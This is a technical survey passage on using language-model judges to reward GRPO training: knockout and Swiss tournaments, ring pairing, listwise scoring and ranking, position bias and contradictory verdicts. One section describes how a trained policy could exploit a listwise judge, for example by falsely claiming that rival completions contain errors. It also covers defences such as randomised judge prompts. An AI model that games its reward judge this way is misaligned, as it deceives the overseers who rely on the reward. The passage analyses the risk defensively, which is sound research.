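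The Swiss system eliminates no completions. Each round pairs completions with the same win-loss record, and the tournament stops after about $\log_2 N$ rounds. Eight completions need three rounds of four matches, or 12 comparisons. One completion finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none, so wins alone leave six of the eight in two three-way ties. ArenaRL breaks these ties with the Buchholz score, the total number of wins by a completion's past opponents. A completion's rank can therefore depend on matches it wasn't in, and two completions with the same number of wins may never have been compared directly.

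### Repeated tournaments

Yang and colleagues deal with unlucky draws by holding several tournaments with a fresh random draw each time. In the simplest version of Tournament-GRPO, completions play in pairs, the winner of each match earns one point and advances, and the tournament ends with a single champion. The champion of eight completions earns three points, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each, and the other four none. After $M$ tournaments, the code adds up each completion's points $s_i$ and rescales the totals so that they run from 0 to 1:

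$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the group's lowest and highest totals, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If three tournaments produce totals of 7, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the rewards are 1, 0.71, 0.43, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14, 0 and 0. This rescaling puts the points on the same scale as the format reward of 0 or 1, which the code adds before computing advantages. If the points were the only reward, standard GRPO would undo the rescaling.

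A single tournament separates the group poorly. Among eight completions, the champion receives an advantage of 2.02, the runner-up 1.07, the two losing semi-finalists 0.12 and the other four −0.83. Averaging over repeated tournaments breaks up these ties but doesn't produce a win rate, because a knockout rewards the top places disproportionately. With a judge that never errs, the best completion always earns three points. The second-best earns two, one or none, depending on when it meets the best, and averages 1.43. The third-best averages 1.00 and the fourth-best 0.69. After many tournaments, the advantages of these four would approach 2.32, 0.61, 0.14 and −0.21, whereas judging every pair would give them 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22. Repeated tournaments therefore train the policy mainly to imitate the best completion in the group, which helps if the judge can identify it reliably.

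Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge sees four completions at a time and picks two. Two such calls reduce eight completions to four, and a third picks the final two. Each tournament takes three calls instead of seven, but it doesn't rank the two finalists, and each call is a small listwise judgement.

When the judge compares two responses at a time, each tournament takes seven calls. Three tournaments therefore take 21 calls and four take 28, the same number as judging every pair once. A training run took 67.8 hours with three tournaments, 73.1 with four and 88.6 with every pair, so the number of calls does not fully determine the training time.

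Running more tournaments did not steadily improve the trained policy. On Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports, the policies trained with one, two, three, four and eight tournaments scored 42.4, 51.0, 52.3, 46.3 and 47.0 after the first epoch, and 50.2, 53.0, 47.8, 55.0 and 53.8 after the second. The policy trained with three tournaments scored highest after the first epoch and lowest after the second. Yang and colleagues attribute such reversals to an interaction between the tournament's design and the stage of training. But each result comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs could explain much of the pattern.

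### ArenaRL's comparison of schemes

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each of their five schemes, using groups of eight, and tested the resulting models on 250 travel-planning queries. Two proprietary models compared each answer with a fixed baseline answer. The mean win rate is the share of untied comparisons that the tested model won, averaged over five kinds of task. It was 16.4 per cent before reinforcement learning.

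| Scheme | Comparisons, group of 8 | Comparisons, group of 16 | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 15 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9 |

The seeded bracket used half as many comparisons as judging every pair and came within 0.4 points of its score. The order of the schemes is plausible, but most of the gaps are small for a test of this size. With 250 queries, a win rate near 32 per cent has a sampling error of roughly three points, not counting variation between training runs. On queries that ask for nearby places, the seeded bracket scored 69.9 and all pairs 66.3, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that seeding filters out noise. There were only 50 such queries, so chance could easily produce that difference.

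The comparison also does not show why the seeded bracket did better than double elimination, since the two differ in both the draw and the number of defeats allowed. It measures only the trained policies, so it does not show how often a bracket reproduces the order that judging every pair would have given.

A stronger argument for brackets is that they make larger groups practical. A seeded bracket of 16 needs 30 comparisons, only two more than the 28 needed to judge every pair in a group of eight. When Zhang and colleagues increased the group from 8 to 16 with the seeded bracket, the mean win rate rose from 32.5 to 41.8 per cent. Judging every pair gained only 0.4 points, though the larger group also required the policy to generate twice as many completions.

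*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps the seeded bracket and the rank reward but also has the judge name the steps that won each match for an agent. These steps earn more credit in later rounds, on the reasoning that the opponents there are stronger. The code divides each step's credit by the largest in the trajectory, which gives a value $g$ between 0 and 1. If the trajectory's advantage $A$ is positive, the step receives $A(1+g)$; otherwise it keeps $A$. The step with the most credit in a champion's trajectory gets an advantage of 3.06 instead of 1.53. However, later opponents also tend to be closer in quality, so the judge may find it harder to tell which step made the difference.

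### How laboratories choose pairs

NVIDIA has used two schemes in its Nemotron models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the policy sampled 16 responses per prompt. The team decided that comparing all 120 pairs would take too much computation, so it arranged the responses in a ring and compared each with the next, which took 16 calls. Each response appeared in two comparisons, once in each position. A judge with 235 billion parameters reasoned about the two responses, gave each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and added a ranking score from 1 to 6, where 1 meant the first response was far better. A response's basic reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

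The ring works only because the judge gives scores, since a win rate from two matches would have to be 0, 1/2 or 1. Even with scores, any two responses have just a 13 per cent chance of being compared directly, so most of the ranking depends on scores from different calls with different opponents. If a strong neighbour makes a response look worse, that response's reward depends partly on its place in the ring.

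When the two helpfulness scores in a comparison are equal, the code breaks the tie with the ranking score $s_r$. It adds $3.5 - s_r$ to the first response's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. If both score 4 and the ranking score is 2, the first ends up with 5.5 and the second with 2.5. This correction can separate tied responses by as much as five points, whereas unequal scores on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most four.

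The final reward also depends on length, because the policy's reasoning grew rapidly during training even though the judge saw only the answers. Within each group, the response with the shortest reasoning gets half a point more than the one with the longest, and the same rule applies separately to answer length. The shortest response can get another half point if its basic reward reaches the group's 80th percentile. The team reports that verbosity fell by 30 per cent without a loss of accuracy.

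*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same base model for its judge and combines scores in the same way, but it compares all pairs of responses, with the stated aim of getting a high-quality training signal.

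## Listwise judging, where one call covers the whole group

A listwise judge reads the whole group in one call, so it can compare each completion with all the others. For a group of eight completions averaging 1,000 tokens, that call contains 8,000 tokens of completions. Judging every pair separately takes 28 calls containing 56,000 tokens of completions, because the judge reads each completion seven times.

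The judge returns a score for each completion, a strict ranking, or ordered tiers that can each hold several completions. Suppose it finds one completion best, two equally good and one worst. Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 record both the tie and the unequal gaps around it, while tiers record only the tie. In a strict ranking, the judge must place one of the equal completions above the other, and under the rank formula standard GRPO then gives them advantages of 0.45 and −0.45.

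### Scores for every completion

RULER, which OpenPipe released in July 2025, has the judge score a group of agent trajectories. These usually open with the same system message, which holds the agent's standing instructions, so the code sends the shared opening to the judge only once. If eight trajectories share an opening of 3,000 tokens and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text, the input shrinks from 32,000 tokens to 11,000.

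The judge works out the agent's goal from the system message and scores each trajectory from 0 to 1 for how well it achieves that goal. Developers can supply their own criteria. In an example from OpenPipe, the judge reads three attempts at a joke about computers. It gives 0.9 to a joke about computers crashing parties, 0.5 to a plainer pun and 0.1 to a fact about the colour of the sky, with a short explanation for each. Standard GRPO would turn these scores into advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

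The method is easy to apply to a new task because it needs neither labelled data nor a purpose-built reward function. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses a RULER reward as a baseline when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, scores groups of six with reasoning effort set to the minimum.

### Strict rankings

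A general-purpose language model can produce a strict ranking if the prompt asks for one. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach as its listwise baseline, and *AgentTune* (2026), a framework for training agents that use tools, offers it as a judging mode. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a dedicated Ranking Reward Model to supply the rankings for its method, RLRR (reinforcement learning with relative rewards).

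The model is a pretrained language model with a classification head, an extra output layer that predicts an order instead of writing text. It ranks four responses at a time. If each possible order is a separate class, four responses require 24 classes and eight would require 40,320, which may be one reason the model ranks so few at once.

To build training rankings for mathematics, the team places every response with a correct final answer above every response with an incorrect one, and orders the responses within each group by the scores of an existing reward model. Suppose two correct responses score 2.1 and 1.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.9 and 0.3. The scores agree with the known answers, so the ranking follows them. If one of the incorrect responses had scored 1.7, higher than one of the correct ones, the team would have discarded the scores for all four responses and taken the ranking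 from a stronger language model.

The Ranking Reward Model therefore learns to separate correct from incorrect responses, but among equally correct ones it mostly learns to reproduce the older reward model's ranking. That ranking can favour long responses, which Niu and colleagues correct for during policy training. The code splits a group of eight responses into two sets of four, and the model ranks each set. The code then merges the rankings by sorting all eight responses by correctness, then sorting correct responses by length in bands of 2,048 tokens, shortest first, and finally using the model's ranking. On mathematics problems, the model's ranking affects only the order of correct responses in the same length band and the order of incorrect responses.

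This leaves the model little influence, and a control run supports that reading. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3 per cent with standard GRPO, 38.0 with the model's rankings, and 37.5 when the team kept correct responses above incorrect ones but otherwise ordered them at random.

For problems with checkable answers, the reward for the response in place $k_i$ is

$$r_i = v_i + \tau \tanh\!\left(\frac{k_{\max}}{k_i} - 1\right)$$

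Here $v_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, $k_{\max}$ is the last place, and $\tau$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. Niu and colleagues chose the hyperbolic tangent to favour the top places while limiting the size of the bonus. But with eight distinct places, the top two get almost the same bonus, 0.1000 and 0.0995. The fourth gets 0.0762, the sixth gets 0.0322 and the eighth gets 0.

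If all eight responses are correct, only these bonuses differ, and standard GRPO enlarges them into advantages of 1.12, 1.10, 0.93, 0.47, −0.13, −0.71, −1.20 and −1.58. To avoid training the policy away from correct answers, the code then raises a correct response's advantage to −0.001 if it is lower, so the lower four responses have almost no effect. The code also caps an incorrect response's advantage at 0.001.

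RLRR uses the linear rank formula alone for writing and other tasks without checkable answers, and splitting the group can do more damage there. Suppose the code uses each response's place within its set of four as its rank. If three of the group's best four responses land in the same set, at least one of them must place third or lower and receive a negative advantage. Even if the model makes no errors, a random split gives negative advantages to an average of 0.51 of the best four responses. The average for an unseeded knockout tournament was 0.86.

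The training data for writing also differ from what the model receives during policy training. The team generated the responses with models of various sizes, so they probably vary more in quality than eight samples from one policy.

### Tiers that allow ties

*Prioritizing the Best* introduced Groupwise Ranking Reward in April 2026. The method ranks only completions whose final answers are correct. The policy answers questions about images, and a rule-based verifier checks its final answers but not whether the reasoning supports them. In one of the paper's examples, the model derives −11 but gives 10 as its final answer, and training on final answers alone would still reward that completion.

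The policy samples eight completions for each question, and the verifier checks them. The judge, an open-weight OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, then receives the question, the reference answer and the completions that passed, but not the image. Its instructions are to check the reasoning step by step, penalise miscalculations and unsupported assumptions, and give equal ranks to solutions that are equally correct and use similar reasoning. The reply must list every candidate exactly once in a fixed format that code can read.

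The code converts the tiers into a bonus between −0.5 and 0.5, which averages zero across the completions that passed, and adds it to the verifier's reward of 1. Every correct completion therefore earns at least 0.5, while an incorrect one earns 0, but a correct completion can still fall below the group's average. If seven of eight pass and the judge ranks them without ties, the average reward is 0.875. The three lowest-ranked correct completions earn 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50, so the update makes them less probable. RLRR's limits on advantages would prevent this, but *Prioritizing the Best* allows it in order to discourage correct answers with weak reasoning.

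The verifier also shortens the judge's list, because the judge ranks only the completions that pass. If fewer than two pass, there is nothing to rank. Otherwise, the judge can concentrate on differences the verifier cannot detect. The procedure depends on checkable answers, so it doesn't extend directly to counselling or story writing.

### Why a shared context should help

OpenPipe's co-founder, posting as kcorbitt in *Show HN*, a launch announcement on the forum Hacker News, argued that ranking trajectories relative to one another sidesteps the calibration problems of most language-model judges. A simple model of the judge's error shows when this is true. Let completion $i$ receive the score

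$$s_i = q_i + c + e_i$$

where $q_i$ is its true quality, $c$ is an error common to every score in the call, and $e_i$ is an error specific to that completion. Subtracting the group mean removes $c$, like any other shift that the whole group shares. In pointwise judging, each completion has a separate call with its own error $c_i$, so the difference from the average error, $c_i - \bar c$, remains in the advantage.

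Suppose four completions deserve 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. If a listwise call scores each one 0.10 too low, it returns 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and the advantages don't change. Four separate calls with errors of −0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0.05 return 0.60, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60, which gives the best completion the same score as the worst. *Prioritizing the Best* found that rewards varied less when groupwise ranking was repeated than when pointwise scoring was, which fits this account.

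An error that affects the whole call does not necessarily cancel. A judge that gives accuracy too much weight throughout a call applies the same standard to every completion, but it still favours accurate answers over clear ones.

The other completions can also give the judge useful information. If most solutions in a list handle an awkward special case, the judge is more likely to detect one that omits it. The same comparison can mislead the judge when most solutions share a mistake.

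### Failures that affect the whole group

Because one call determines every reward in the group, one bad reply from the judge can affect more rewards than in the other formats. Suppose 2 per cent of the judge's replies are unusable. In pointwise judging, about 15 per cent of groups of eight lose at least one score but keep the others. In listwise judging, only 2 per cent of groups are affected, but they lose all eight scores. Both formats lose 2 per cent of scores on average.

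Longer lists may raise the failure rate, since the judge has more chances to omit a completion or list it twice. If a reply contains seven valid scores out of eight, the code can still train on the seven. For production use, OpenPipe recommends a RULER setting that drops the whole group when judging fails. This wastes the group's completions but avoids training on made-up rewards. The dropped groups may not be a random sample, though. If the longest trajectories most often exceed the judge's input limit, dropping their groups shifts training towards tasks that take fewer steps. If each of the Ranking Reward Model's classes is a complete order, the model can only output a valid ranking.

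A listwise judge can return a readable reply that is wrong about the whole group. Suppose the judge misreads the question in 10 per cent of calls. With separate calls, about 57 per cent of groups of eight contain a misjudged completion, but few contain more than two. With listwise calls, 90 per cent of groups are unaffected, but in the rest the judge scores all eight completions against the wrong question. If the misreading lowers every score equally, the error cancels when the advantages are computed. But if the judge looks for a summary when the prompt asked for a critique, it gives the highest ranks to the completions that summarise. Standard GRPO then gives that group the same spread of advantages as any other.

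A judge can also rank solutions to difficult questions wrongly even when it understands what the questions ask. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested this outside GRPO on 15,336 questions from four reasoning benchmarks. They sampled many solutions to each question, recorded the share that were correct, and had a judge order sets of them without seeing the final answers. They then measured how often the judge ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one, which would happen half the time by chance. The judge did worse than chance on the questions that the generating model least often answered correctly. Its accuracy rose with the share of correct solutions, and the fitted curve reached half of its full rise above chance at a share of 14.7 per cent, slightly more than one correct completion in a group of eight (12.5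 per cent).

Ji and colleagues repeated the test on 12,184 questions, with two correct and six wrong solutions in every list. Accuracy still depended on how often the generating model answered the question correctly, so the number of correct solutions in the list does not explain the pattern. They conclude that questions the model rarely answers correctly tend to produce correct and incorrect reasoning that is hard to tell apart. In GRPO, a listwise judge would be least reliable on the prompts the policy most often gets wrong, where it could reinforce a plausible mistake over the one correct answer. Scoring each solution separately might fail on the same questions, so the result points to a problem with difficult prompts more than with listwise judging.

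Another risk is that text in one completion changes how the judge treats the others. In pointwise judging, a persuasive completion can raise only its own score. In a list, a completion that confidently states a false figure may also lead the judge to mark down correct answers that disagree with it. A completion could also claim that the other candidates contain errors. If the judge believes such claims, GRPO may train the policy to make them more often.

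*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) provides some evidence that items in a shared context affect one another. To find the first wrong step in each of several solutions, the method joins the solutions and proposed labels for their steps into one text, then measures the probability a language model assigns to those labels given all the earlier text. The score could be misleadingly high when the labels put the first error at the same step in every solution, regardless of where the real errors were. Similarly, when a judge writes scores one after another, three scores of 0.8 may make a fourth 0.8 more likely, whatever the quality of the fourth completion.

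*AgentTune* has several defences against policies that exploit the judge. It picks the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that the policy can't adapt to one wording. For agents that answer from retrieved documents, it also caps the score at 0.2 if the answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved text. The cap works however persuasive the answer is, but it does not protect the other completions in the list. The framework also counts relative scoring as a defence, but in GRPO this adds little protection against inflated scores. Subtracting the mean already removes inflation that the whole group shares, and a trick that appears in only one completion still raises that completion's score above the rest.

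### How many completions fit in one list

OpenPipe recommends 4 to 8 trajectories per group and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge. It also suggests using a larger group if rankings are inconsistent, but doesn't give a size at which the benefit ends. As a rule of thumb for training listwise reward models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly gives 4 to 8 items as typical and warns that lists of more than 16 add noise without much benefit.

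A longer list increases the amount of text and the number of completions the judge has to keep apart. Eight research reports of 10,000 tokens each make an input of 80,000 tokens, while eight short answers may take fewer than 2,000. The amount of text alone does not predict accuracy well. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the effect of output length on judges' accuracy depended on the dataset. On one benchmark, all four judges did better on moderately short outputs than on the shortest or longest. On another, some judges were more accurate on longer outputs. These tests varied the length of the outputs but not the number of outputs in a list.

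In a long input, the judge may also neglect completions in the middle, since language models sometimes make less use of material there than near either end. If the code shuffles the completions, a developer can check for this by comparing the average score at each position over many groups. The averages should be equal if position has no effect, and kcorbitt proposed measuring them as a test of order effects. Neglect might instead narrow the spread of scores in the middle positions, because a judge that makes little use of a completion may give it a middling score. Neither OpenPipe nor Niu and colleagues report such a check.

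*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) varied the number of candidates directly, though outside GRPO and with small, older models. One model wrote critical questions about an argument, and a 9-billion-parameter judge selected three from a pool of 8, 12 or 16. The share of useful questions was 59.3, 57.2 and 57.3 per cent respectively, but the result for the smallest pool varied by about 3.4 points over three runs, so the test shows no clear decline. However, a good judge should benefit from a larger pool because it contains more useful questions, and this judge did not.

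No published GRPO experiment seems to change only the number of completions in each judge call. Yang and colleagues come closest, with some versions of their tournaments showing the judge two completions at a time and others four. Averaged over five settings for the number of repeated tournaments, the trained policies scored 47.8 with two per call and 46.5 with four after the first epoch, and 52.0 and 51.6 after the second. Neither version scored consistently higher across the individual settings, and the two also differ in how many winners each call picks and how many calls a tournament takes.

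Niu and colleagues trained with groups of 4, 8 and 16, but their method splits larger groups into sets of four, so those runs don't test longer lists either. To find the best of 8 or 16 responses, their Ranking Reward Model picks a winner from each set of four and then ranks the winners in a second round.

Splitting a group across calls keeps the lists short but loses some of the benefit of a shared context. If each of two calls scores half the group and one is harsher by 0.10, subtracting the whole group's mean leaves the harsher call's scores 0.05 too low and the other's 0.05 too high. Subtracting each list's own mean would remove this error, but it would also erase any real difference in average quality between the lists. The code could include one completion in both lists and use the gap between its two scores to estimate the difference in harshness, although noise in those scores would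 make the estimate rough.

A developer can measure how list length affects a judge's accuracy without training a policy. They take pairs of completions whose correct order is known, place each pair in lists of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and count how often the judge ranks the better completion higher. Both completions in a pair should come from the same policy, because a judge may rank them correctly in a long list when their differences are obvious but fail when the differences are small.

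## How consistent each format is

A judge's consistency has three parts, and each needs its own test. Repeating a call with the same completions in the same order shows how much the verdict varies by chance. Changing the order of the completions shows whether position affects the verdict. Comparing several verdicts shows whether they conflict, as in a preference cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge can pass one test and fail another. For example, a judge that always picks the answer shown first will give the same verdict every time a call is repeated but change it whenever the answers are swapped.

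A judge can also pass all three tests and still be biased, for instance if it always prefers the longest answer.

### Repeating the same call

*Prioritizing the Best* compares groupwise ranking with pointwise scoring by the same judge. The team sampled eight completions for each of 500 prompts and computed the rewards four times with each method. They set the judge's sampling temperature to 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its replies. The variance of each completion's reward over the four repeats averaged 0.026 for pointwise scores and 0.016 for groupwise rankings, a reduction of 37.6 per cent.

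As with score compression, noise matters only relative to the differences between completions, so the lower figure does not by itself mean a better training signal. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) expresses this relation as reliability, the share of the variance in a judge's quality estimates that reflects true differences, and treats values above 0.7 as acceptable.

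*Prioritizing the Best* does not report the spread of rewards within groups, which is needed to calculate reliability. Given the two noise figures, the rankings are more reliable if their variance within groups is more than 62 per cent of the scores' variance. This is likely when the judge ranks eight completions without ties, because the rewards then have a variance of 0.107. Scores between 0 and 1 would need a standard deviation of 0.42 to be equally reliable, which would put most of them near 0 or 1. But if the judge puts seven completions in one tier and the eighth below them, the variance of the ranking rewards falls to 0.036, and scores with a standard deviation of 0.24 would be equally reliable.

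The set-up may also make the rankings look more consistent than they are. Their rewards already average zero across the ranked completions, while the pointwise scores still contain noise that GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. With eight independent scores, this removes about an eighth of the noise variance. Completions that fail the verifier also always get a ranking reward of zero, so their variance is zero. If the average variance includes them and 40 per cent of completions fail, the variance among the ranked completions is about 0.027, which is no lower than for pointwise scoring.

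*MÖVE* shows, for whole benchmarks, that noise matters more when scores are close together. Ten repeats on 200 examples per task gave confidence intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide for the average scores. These are narrow compared with the full range of scores across models, but about as wide as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking. The differences between completions from one policy are more like the gaps between neighbouring models than the gap between the best and worst.

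### Majority voting

The natural measure of a pairwise judge's consistency is how often a repeated call disagrees with the majority verdict. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times each, and on average 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the majority. The study randomised the order of the two responses, so this figure combines judge noise with order effects. The study deliberately used pairs close in quality, as completions in a GRPO group often are. The rate of disagreement varied widely between pairs. The median was only 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, but for each judge 28 per cent of pairs had rates above 20 per cent.

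Because of this variation, majority voting needs more votes than the average would imply. If every verdict had a 13.6 per cent chance of going against the majority, three votes would recover the majority verdict about 95 per cent of the time. In the study, reaching that rate took 11 votes. Most pairs hardly needed a second vote, but for a pair that splits 60 to 40, even 11 votes produce the minority verdict about a quarter of the time. Eleven votes on each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight would take 308 calls. Stopping the voting on a pair once one side has a clear lead would take fewer calls.

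Wang and colleagues tested voting in training. Their anchor-guided variant isolates the effect of voting better than their all-pairs variant, which added voting and a procedure for resolving cycles at the same time. There, eight votes per comparison raised the trained policy's AlpacaEval2 score by 1.7 to 2.1 points in three of four settings and lowered it by 0.4 points in the fourth. Like averaging repeated scores, voting reduces noise but not bias.

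### Changing the order

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that position can shift a judge's preferences by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. It recommends judging each pair in both orders, accepting the verdict if the same response wins twice, and otherwise recording a tie.

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge picks the same response when the two responses are swapped. A judge that guesses at random is consistent half the time, and one that always picks the first response is never consistent. Across 11 judges, consistency was much lower on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning problems, than on three benchmarks of helpfulness, long-form answers and summaries. This suggests order effects in GRPO will be worst on the prompts that are hardest to judge.

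The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to ignore the order. For each pair, the judge produced 32 judgements, 16 in each order. Each judgement's advantage was the sum of two parts, one relative to all 32 judgements and the other relative to the 16 in the same order. Comparing all 32 together teaches the judge to treat both orders as the same question. Consistency on JudgeBench rose from 68.9 to 81.1 per cent. Standard GRPO reached 77.7 per cent when the training data contained every pair in both orders, but took twice as long.

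After training, the judge also picked the better response in both orders more often, on 56.9 per cent of pairs, up from 49.1. The share it got wrong in both orders, found by subtracting these figures from the consistency rates, rose too, from 19.7 to 24.3 per cent. The judge was consistent more often, but its consistent verdicts were no more accurate, with about 70 per cent right after training and 71 per cent before.

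In listwise judging, the average effect of position can be small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) examined 15,000 rankings of five responses. Without any position effect, the response in each position would be ranked first 20 per cent of the time, and the observed rates ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 per cent. But a judge that favours the first response in some lists and the last in others may still look nearly neutral on average.

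*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found evidence of this problem in recommendation lists. It compared models' rankings of the same items presented in different orders, and found that the consistency of the rankings did not always match the models' average bias towards particular positions. Comparing average scores by position is therefore only a partial check, and it is better to judge the same group in several orders and count how many pairs of completions change places. Training on shuffled lists may not solve the problem. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), models trained this way to rank search results still did worse when the relevant passages did not come first.

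Pointwise judging avoids these effects between completions, but the order of the text inside the rubric can still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked responses by their rubric scores, once with a fixed order in the rubric and once with the order balanced. Even for the judge with the least average bias, the top-ranked response changed on 21 to 38 per cent of prompts, though judge noise may account for some of the changes. Using the same rubric order for a whole group does not fully remove the effect of order, because it is larger for some responses than for others.

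### What shuffling does to position bias

Shuffling turns position bias into noise, although the bias can still affect any single group. Yu (2026) proves a version of this for pairwise verdicts in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*. If the judge sometimes picks whichever item comes first, and the order is independent of what the policy did, the bias increases the variance of the update but doesn't change its expected value. The proof applies to advantages that are not divided by the group's standard deviation. In a simulated moon-landing task, policies trained on verdicts with artificial position bias averaged a final return of 250, compared with 262 for policies trained on clean verdicts.

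The order in which a judge sees completions can easily introduce a length bias by accident. If the training code lists completions in the order they finish generating, the shortest tend to come first, so a judge that prefers the first position will favour short answers. Shuffling the completions randomly prevents this.

Judging each pair in both orders is better still, because it cancels a simple preference for the first or second response. A listwise judge can similarly read the group in two calls, once in the original order and once in reverse. Averaging the results cancels a bias that changes steadily from first to last position, but completions in the middle stay there in both calls, so any neglect of them remains.

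### Three formats on the same items

Yu also compared scoring, ranking and direct comparison on the same 2,046 short descriptions of a simulated lunar lander's behaviour, taken from 279 moments in the training of a control policy. Each description covered what happened from one moment to the end of the attempt, including the lander's positions, speeds and engine use. The simulator's reward for the rest of the attempt determined the correct order.

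Two of Google's models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the descriptions in three ways. They scored each one from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions from the same moment with ties allowed, and compared selected pairs. Each ranking covered about seven descriptions, close to the size of a typical GRPO group. Accuracy is the share of pairs in the correct order, with ties counting as half right, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

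| | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of scoring (%) | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| Accuracy of ranking (%) | 64.3 | 65.7 |
| Accuracy of direct comparison (%) | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| Ranking's lead over scoring, in points (95% interval) | 7.2 (5.5 to 9.0) | 10.5 (8.5 to 12.5) |
| Comparison's lead over scoring, in points (95% interval) | 8.2 (5.3 to 11.2) | 9.9 (6.2 to 13.6) |

Direct comparison covered only 823 of the 6,792 pairs, so its lead does not exactly match the accuracy difference in the table. When the descriptions appeared in a different order, Flash's rankings had a consistency of 0.87 and Flash-Lite's 0.74.

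Much of the gap comes from ties. The scores tied on 47 per cent of pairs for Flash-Lite and 50 per cent for Flash. Flash gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9. Excluding tied pairs, scoring was right about 63 per cent of the time for Flash-Lite and 61 per cent for Flash, which is much closer to ranking, although the remaining pairs may also be easier. The scoring prompt defined only the ends of the scale, as "very bad" and "ideal", and a fuller rubric might have produced fewer ties.

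These descriptions are also very different from chat completions, since they consist mostly of physical measurements. The simulator's reward does not always match the goal in the judge's prompt. Both judges ranked crashes below other outcomes almost every time, but when one lander came to rest and another ran out of time, they agreed with the reward on only 62 to 66 per cent of pairs. In 76 per cent of the timeouts, the lander was already standing still on the ground with its engines firing slightly, so the judges' answers were often reasonable even when they differed from the reward. All three formats were close to chance when the true difference was small. The experiment supports comparing completions over scoring them when differences are clear, but gives little reason to expect any format to separate nearly equal ones.

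### Contradictory verdicts

A single set of scores or a single ranking cannot contain a cycle, because it already puts the completions in order. This consistency comes from the format and is not evidence of accuracy. Pairwise verdicts come from separate calls, so they can contradict one another.

Liu and colleagues define the cycle incidence rate as the percentage of groups whose pairwise verdicts contain a cycle, counting a tie as no preference. They measured it on groups of one preferred and three rejected responses from the RewardBench2 benchmark. They report rates of roughly 5 to 9 per cent for five models released in 2025, including 5.0 for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Random verdicts without ties would produce cycles in 62.5 per cent of groups of four.

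A judge that rarely produces cycles can still be wrong often, because many errors create no cycle. If the judge reverses two neighbours in an otherwise correct order, the result is just a different order. A single error creates a cycle only when the two completions are at least two places apart, as three of the six pairs in a group of four are. If errors were independent and equally likely for every pair, an error rate of 2 per cent would therefore produce cycles in about 6 per cent of groups. One judge, Qwen3-32B, had cycles in 6.7 per cent of groups, yet chose the preferred response in only 85.7 per cent of comparisons. Most of its errors must have been swaps between neighbours or the result of consistent bias.

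Larger groups also contain more sets of three completions that could form a cycle. A group of four contains 4 such sets, and a group of eight contains 56. At the rate for Qwen3-32B, a group of eight would contain about one three-way cycle on average if each set were equally likely to form one. Groups from a single policy may contain more, since *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that contradictions generally became more common as the models behind the responses became closer in ability. It also found that a weaker judge produced more contradictions.

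*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning before the verdict made pairwise judges more accurate but also more contradictory. Prompting has had mixed results in reducing contradictions. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited success. Liu and colleagues lowered Qwen3-32B's cycle rate to 2.3 per cent by telling it to declare a tie whenever in doubt, but its accuracy fell to 76.8 per cent. Ties leave fewer clear verdicts that could contradict each other, so a low cycle rate can simply reflect many ties.

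### Removing the verdicts that form cycles

Liu and colleagues propose Topological Consensus Rewards, which discards verdicts to remove cycles. It looks for an order of the completions that agrees with as many verdicts as possible and drops the rest. Finding the best order is computationally hard in general, so the method uses an approximation that takes under a millisecond for a group of eight completions.

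Their example has five completions and ten verdicts. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The last verdict creates cycles, such as B beating C, C beating E, and E beating B.

The method first looks for a completion with no losses, which is A, and puts it first. Each of the remaining four has at least one win and one loss against the others, so none clearly belongs at the front or back. The method then picks the completion with the most wins minus losses. B and C tie at +1, and the example places B next. Once B is removed, C has no losses and goes next, followed by D and then E. The order is A, B, C, D, E. Only E's win over B contradicts it, so the method drops that verdict and keeps the other nine.

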